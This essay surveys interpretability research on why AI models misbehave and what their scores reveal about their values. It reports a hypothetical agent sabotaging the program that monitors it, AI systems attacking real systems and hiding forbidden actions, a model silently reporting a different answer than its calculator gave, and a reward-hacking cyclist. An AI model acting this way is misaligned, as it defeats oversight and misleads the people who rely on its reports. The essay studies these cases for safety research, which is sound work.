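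Deception probes can also make the opposite error and react to any false statement. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tests for this with false statements that aren't deceptive, which it elicits by asking a model to be obviously sarcastic or to say what a 14th-century farmer would believe. A probe that classified these answers as deceptive would be detecting falsehood rather than an intention to mislead.

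### Investigating real misbehaviour

In an exercise with a planted objective, the auditors know there is something to find. Companies more often start with a bad action and have to work out why it happened. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the program that monitors it, which might be scheming or a mistake.

How a company should respond to a model's concerning behaviour depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple text filter may be enough for an innocent error, whereas a model that meant to subvert its developers would need stronger and more expensive measures. It calls the investigation of such cases *model forensics*. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, provides six settings in which models acting as agents do something concerning, for investigators to practise on. Its procedure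 starts with a list of possible explanations, which should stop an investigator from concluding too early that the model had bad intentions.

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders in investigations of this kind. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

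In that investigation, the researchers went from a readout to a hypothesis about training and then to the data, so it comes closer to passing the explanation test than most of the cases here. Retraining the model without the examples would have shown how much of the behaviour they caused, but the researchers did not report doing this.

In another case, the descriptions made a sinister explanation less likely. Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 used the calculator but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and they suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. A separate analysis of the network's features supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more than the calculator's result did.

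Investigations like these have become a priority for Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a shift from the long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less about why they acted.

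Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of an Anthropic study in which simple steering dealt with a model's awareness of being tested more effectively than complex methods did.

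OpenAI has also changed how it looks for the features inside a network that cause misbehaviour. It used to compare two closely related models, only one of which misbehaved, and pick out the features that differed most. But those features may not cause the misbehaviour, and investigators often have no second model. OpenAI now uses only the misbehaving model and estimates each feature's effect from the slope, meaning how much the output changes for a small change in the feature. These estimates can mislead, so important findings still need to be tested by changing the feature directly and observing the output.

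It is still unclear how much such tools add to ordinary experiments. In Anthropic's CHIVE procedure, an AI agent investigates an unexpected behaviour by rerunning the model 5 to 15 times, changing the prompt differently each time. If the behaviour stops when one detail changes, that detail probably helped cause it. Anthropic also compared several systems that tried to predict the model's behaviour, and none of those with interpretability tools did better than one that saw only the transcript. Changing the prompt can reveal what triggers a behaviour, but it would not by itself have led anyone to the mistranslated training examples.

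## Whether finding what scores highest explains why it scores highest

Swapping "vodka" for "champagne" helped Anthropic's researchers work out what triggered the Russian answers, and the mistranslated training examples suggested where the behaviour came from. "Why does the system value this?" combines several questions of this kind, and searching for high-value inputs answers few of them.

### Four questions in one

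Suppose someone searches for the screen that the Keys and Chests critic rates highest and finds a maze full of keys. Asking why the critic rates this screen highest could mean any of the following.

| Question | Possible answer | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature raises the score? | Patches with a certain shape and colour | Scenes that differ in only one feature |
| Does the agent want keys for themselves or as a means? | As a means, because keys open chests | Levels where keys no longer open anything |
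| What in training produced the valuation? | Chests outnumbered keys, so every extra key paid off | Retraining with one part of the training changed |
| What role does the score play in choice? | None, because the actor picks the moves | Changing the score inside the network and watching the agent |

What scores highest and why it scores highest are largely independent questions. Someone who knows that a certain shape raises the score can't tell from that whether the agent would still pursue the shape if the game had no chests.

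Telling means from ends is especially hard, because a critic can assign the same value to a key that leads to a chest and a key that earns points by itself. Removing the link between keys and chests can test which kind the agent is collecting, but only if the agent can notice the change. If it then stops collecting keys, they were a means. If it continues, it may want keys as an end, but it may also be acting from habit or not have noticed the change.

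In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four similar questions about animals. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) lists them under their current names: mechanism, ontogeny (how a trait develops in the individual), phylogeny (how it arose in the species' ancestors) and adaptive significance. Mechanism corresponds roughly to what raises a network's score and what the score does. Training resembles ontogeny because it shapes a single network, but it also resembles natural selection because it keeps whatever earns reward.

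Tinbergen also warned against assuming that the pressure that maintains a trait also produced it. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, quotes his point that showing a trait's survival value proves only that selection keeps the trait in place now. The same mistake is easy to make with trained networks. A valuation that earns reward at the end of training may have arisen for another reason, as the reward models' leanings towards love or freedom did.

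### A peak hides the trade-offs

Even a perfect search for the highest-scoring answer doesn't reveal most of what a system values. Suppose two reward models score an answer on its accuracy, x, and its friendliness, y, each from 0 to 1. One computes 2x + y and the other x + 2y. Both give their highest score when x and y are 1, so finding that answer wouldn't show that the first model gives more weight to accuracy and the second to friendliness.

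| Answer | 2x + y | x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and friendly (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate but cold (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Friendly but wrong (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Cold and wrong (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both models score the same answer highest and the same answer lowest. But a chat model trained on one would learn to correct a user's mistake, and a chat model trained on the other would learn to go along with it whenever a correction would seem cold. Such conflicts between accuracy and warmth are common, and few options are best in every respect. A researcher who looked only at the highest and lowest scores would miss this difference and conclude that the two models had the same values.

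Researchers can solve this by comparing imperfect options, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they fitted utilities to choices. A search can also help if the researcher then moves away from the peak. Lowering accuracy from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score by 0.2 points in the first model and 0.1 in the second, which reveals the difference in weights. This works here because the limits on x and y stop the search while the score is still rising. At a rounded peak, small steps in any direction change the score very little, so the researcher has to take larger ones. If the weights differ from one region to another, as they can in a neural network, steps near the peak reveal only the trade-offs there.

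### Exaggerated stimuli

Tinbergen studied a case in animals where an artificial object scored higher than the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Other birds will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

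The rod reveals a lot about the mechanism behind the chicks' pecking, which responds to redness, thinness and sharp contrast rather than to a whole gull. It doesn't reveal that pecking gets them fed, or how the response arose. It would also be odd to conclude that chicks value red rods above their parents. In nature, a parent's bill almost always set off the response, so natural selection didn't weaken the response to a rod. Trained networks have the same kind of gap, because training never corrects their scores for inputs it doesn't include.

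Neuroscientists have since searched for such stimuli directly. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex to guide an image generator. The resulting images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The neurons also tended to respond more strongly to new images that more closely resembled the evolved ones, so the evolved images helped predict the neurons' ordinary responses.

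A later experiment shows that the image a search finds depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for each recording site, one with a generator that draws textures and the other with a generator that draws realistic objects. At one site in a higher visual area, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. The neurons fired about equally for both. The curve of the bird's neck resembled the curved surface, but someone who had seen only the bird image might have called them bird neurons.

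Across all the sites, pairs of images from the same site shared local features only slightly more than pairs from different sites. The researchers estimated which parts of each image drove the response and mapped them. The typical correlation between two images' maps was 0.13 for the same site and close to zero for different sites. Overall similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. Shared features therefore plausibly explain why such different images can work equally well, though many pairs must have had little visibly in common.

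The same comparison would be useful for Rupprecht and colleagues' game screens and driving scenes. Researchers could search with two very different generators and keep only what both sets of images share. This would help separate the agent's influence on the images from the generator's.

Wang and Ponce also moved away from the best images, as the trade-off example recommends. They changed the final image of a search in small steps along 10 to 20 directions and recorded the response. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that affected the neurons gave a response curve that fell on both sides, and 12% gave one that kept rising in one direction. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A curve that keeps rising means that the search stopped before it reached a peak, so the final image shows only which way the response increases and isn't the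 one that excites the neurons most.

### Different values, same behaviour

A value estimate can also change drastically without any change in what an agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while studying reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent extra rewards to help it learn. Klassen's slides on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe how extra rewards backfired when researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

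The solution is to take back the extra reward when the agent leaves. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount for each step of delay. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which counts for γ times as much because it comes a step later, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first move. The same happens at every later step. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. Since nothing the agent does can change that total, the best policy stays the same.

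The estimates do not. Take a chain in which an agent moves from A to B and from B to a goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.9. B is worth 1, because the goal is one step away, and A is worth 0.9. Arriving at B earns nothing, so B is valuable purely as a means. Now set Φ(B) = 5 and every other potential to 0:

reward for A to B = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

reward for B to the goal = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

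value of B = −4

value of A = 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9

B's value has fallen from above A's to far below it, while A's is unchanged. A search for the highest-value state would find B in the original agent and A in the shaped agent, even though both agents head for the goal.

The comparison between actions is what stays fixed. Suppose the agent can also wait for a step at B.

| At B | Original reward | Shaped reward |
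|---|---|---|
| Move to the goal | 1 | −4 |
| Wait one step, then move | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| Advantage of moving at once | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Subtracting Φ(B) lowers the value of every action at B equally. Rupprecht and colleagues' search for Atari screens where the agent's best and worst actions differed most in value would therefore find the same screens after shaping. Their searches for high-value and low-value screens might not. Klassen notes that in the extreme case, where the potential equals each state's original value, every state is worth exactly zero. An agent could then play perfectly even though its critic assigned no input a high value.

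Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, preserves the optimal policy in every environment. The estimates can shift without a change in the reward. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner whose value estimates start at Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. For a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two learners apart by watching them.

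The absolute level of the value estimates can still matter in a situation outside training. Suppose the original and shaped agents, which both act on their value estimates, behave identically until engineers add a "quit" button to the chain. Neither agent has been trained on the button, and both happen to estimate its value at 0. At B, the original agent would carry on to the goal because it values doing so at 1, but the shaped agent would quit because it values carrying on at −4.

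Reward models have a similar freedom, because training depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the scores for another, would not change the model's predictions about which answer to a prompt is preferred. Scores for different prompts are therefore not directly comparable, which is a problem for a search for the highest-scoring combination of prompt and answer, but not for Christian and colleagues' comparison of words as answers to a single question.

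### Inferring preferences from behaviour

In the shaping theorem, the agent always acts optimally. Real agents make mistakes, and then almost any preference can fit what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the combination, p(R). Three absurd combinations fit any agent perfectly:

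| Planner | Reward | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Flawlessly rational |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Always acting against its own interests |
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Without preferences |

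Watching the agent in more situations doesn't help, because all three fit even a record of what it would do in every possible situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because each absurd combination of preferences and a way of pursuing them needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any sensible combination also has an opposite that is almost as simple, in which the agent has the reverse preferences and pursues them as badly as possible. This adds only two minus signs, which cancel out and leave the behaviour unchanged. They conclude that people who agree about what someone wants must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

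Their claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones is less secure. They base it on how detailed human biases are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. But if an agent really works by scoring outcomes and choosing between them, the shortest description of its behaviour may already contain the score and the chooser. The absurd combinations would then have to include both too, so they would be no simpler. The reversed combination would still be a problem, because it differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

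Interpretability can help distinguish an agent's mistakes from its preferences by examining its internals as well as its behaviour. When Hilton and colleagues removed a CoinRun agent's buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws more often. From behaviour alone, it might have been clumsy or fond of buzzsaws. But losing information about buzzsaws caused the extra collisions, so the agent had been using that information to avoid them. A longer recording of the edited agent could not have shown this.

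Internal evidence still needs interpretation. In a forum discussion, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete, perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that the answer would be no, unless someone also had a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Similarly, two parts of a network might both feed into the choice of action, with nothing in the wiring to mark one as the agent's beliefs and the other as its preferences. A researcher might assume that preferences change more slowly than beliefs as new information arrives, or that a part represents a preference if strengthening it makes the agent approach something. These assumptions are reasonable and much weaker than assuming that the agent is rational, but they come from the researcher, not the network.

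### Wanting and liking

Research on the brain gives another reason to ask what a score does. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, distinguishes "wanting", which makes a reward attractive and drives an animal to pursue it, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. In quotation marks, both terms refer to brain processes that can occur with or without conscious feelings. "Wanting" depends on dopamine circuits. It usually accompanies "liking", but one can occur without the other, and Berridge thinks excessive "wanting" can lead to addiction.

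Some of the evidence comes from changing one process and measuring the other. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder to get it, while blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters the animals' "liking" reactions. In a human study Berridge describes, people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions too weak to feel, and chose them over salt water.

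Not everyone accepts that two separate valuations are involved. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal both makes an animal seek the reward and produces the emotion when the reward arrives. Rolls argues that this is more efficient for evolution because genes need to specify each goal only once.

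An animal's pursuit of something does not directly measure its pleasure, and in a network neither measurement can replace the other. The CoinRun agent's score and its pursuit also diverged at the end wall. Ren and colleagues' optimised images raised both the models' choices and their reported wellbeing. That agreement is useful, but experiments on rats show the value of changing one measure at a time. Searching for images that raise a model's reported wellbeing without changing its choices, and for others that do the reverse, would test how closely the two are connected.

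### When a model starts to act on valence

Most readouts do not address the question about training. Berg and Kaiser (2026) addressed it in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* by running the same experiment on one model at several stages of training. Valence means how good or bad a state is.

The researchers built a valence vector by taking a model's average activations on short passages expressing positive states, such as contentment and relief, and subtracting its average activations on passages expressing negative states, such as frustration and dread. The model then read that it was in a place with a meaningless name, such as "Zone K7", and wrote a few sentences about being there. It did this six times for each of two zones, and the researchers added the vector only while it dealt with one of them. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model which zone it would continue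 in.

Models steered in the positive direction tended to choose the steered zone, possibly just because they had written more cheerful sentences about it. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser used passages that the model had written without steering, and added the vector only while the model reread the passages about one of the zones. The text was then the same in every condition. Only the *KV cache* differed, which stores intermediate results for the text a language model has read, and which the model uses when it writes the next word.

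They measured the model's choice as

margin = ln p(steered zone) − ln p(other zone)

If a model gives the steered zone a 60% chance and the other zone 40%, the margin is 0.41. Subtracting the margin for the same text without steering leaves the effect of the stored results. In five of the seven models, this effect followed the direction and strength of the steering. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the vector doesn't simply draw the model's attention to a name.

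The hidden state seems to become a property of the zone rather than a memory of the model's own experience. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them changed the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits had, and also changed its prediction of what a third person who had never been to either zone would choose.

Berg and Kaiser used four published versions of OLMo-2-32B to find out when this behaviour arises. The base version was trained only to predict text. The second was also trained on example answers. The third was then trained with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones without a separate reward model, and the last had further reinforcement learning. Berg and Kaiser gave all four the same transcripts, which the final version had generated.

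In the base model, the hidden valence barely affected the choice. The effect was still small after training on examples, grew mainly during preference training, and fell slightly in the final version. Yet the valence vectors built separately for each version pointed in almost the same direction. The base model therefore already represented the difference between good and bad states, and later training connected that difference to choice. A readout of the representation alone would have looked much the same before and after training made that connection.

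Preference training may have taught the model to base its choices on what it had read, with valence as one example, which would be a less interesting explanation for part of the result. A base model has had little practice at answering direct questions, so its choice may depend on almost nothing about the zones. The visible text also had only a small effect on the base model, and that effect grew through training as well. The researchers showed that valence had a clearer effect than directions such as indoor versus outdoor, but only in fully trained models. Testing those other directions at every stage of training would show whether the new connection to the model's choices was specific to valence.

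Even if it was, the experiment identifies only a stage of training, not the examples responsible. Goodfire's method of removing training examples and retraining could help find them, since it has already worked with models from the same family. If pairs in which people preferred the more cheerful answer created the connection, a model trained without those pairs should be less sensitive to hidden valence.

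In a last experiment, OLMo could use one tool to apply an unexplained "adjustment" to itself and another to remove it. Under strong negative steering, it removed the adjustment on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random vectors and 4–5% for positive ones. It applied positive steering in 13.5% of conversations after having experienced it and in 10% when it had experienced no steering, which was not a significant difference. The model could read its own gloomy sentences, so it may have been reacting to those. The results also show why a list of high-value inputs is incomplete, since a system may do much more to get away from low-value states than to reach high-value ones.

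### What would make a score a desire

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to want something. On one common account, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about. Another account adds that the thing must seem good to whoever wants it. On a third, defended by Timothy Schroeder, to want something is to treat it as a reward, so that representing it drives learning. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right could count as wanting on the first account. It fits Schroeder's account poorly, because the game supplied the reward for the coin and the agent no longer learned once training ended.

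In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin, one of the researchers behind Gemma's preference vector, asks the narrower question of when a state evaluates something. Butlin treats consciousness as a separate requirement for valenced experiences, those that feel good or bad. Under the proposed conditions, the state must track a property that affects how good or bad the thing is, and it must motivate a fitting response, such as continuing an action, pursuing a situation or withdrawing from a threat. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking rather than trigger the action directly. Turning left at a junction out of habit fails to qualify, because nothing in the process treats the junction as good or bad.

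These conditions sort cases that look alike from the outside.

| System | Butlin's assessment |
|---|---|
| A network that receives a reward in ordinary training | The reward arrives after the network has processed the input and changes only its weights, so it can't evaluate that input |
| The value network of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A candidate, since it evaluates possible future positions and so makes the moves that lead to them more or less likely |
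| The action values of an Atari-playing DQN | More like feelings of motivation, since they are the result of evaluating actions and not an input to further thinking |

By the same reasoning, the CoinRun critic fails once training is over, because its estimate no longer influences any move. But Gemma's preference vector tracks how much the current persona favours a task, and steering it changes the model's choice. Butlin suspects that the vector comes more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning, in which case the model would be representing a character's preference.

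A rival view holds that looking for such a state is a mistake, because a goal is only the best description of what a system does. Daniel Dennett, the view's best-known defender, gave the example of a chess program designer who said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful for beating the program, although nothing in the program's code represented that aim. The tendency came from many other rules working together. The Sokoban agent's preference for short routes is similar, because it is a by-product of how the agent's search is timed.

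Interpretability is still useful on Dennett's view. If changing one activation sends the maze-solving mouse to a new place, a description that mentions the activation predicts more than one based on behaviour alone. But his view differs from the view that goals are states inside the system when applied to the two agents in the chain, which act identically until someone adds a quit button. If a goal is just the best description of behaviour, the agent that rates B at −4 doesn't dislike B any more than the other does. If goals are internal states, it first matters whether anything uses the −4. While the agent only compares actions at B, the number cancels out and there is no reason to call it dislike. Once the agent compares −4 with the untrained 0 for quitting, the number changes what it does, and the case for calling it a dislike of B becomes stronger, although the number still came from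 a term added only to speed up learning.
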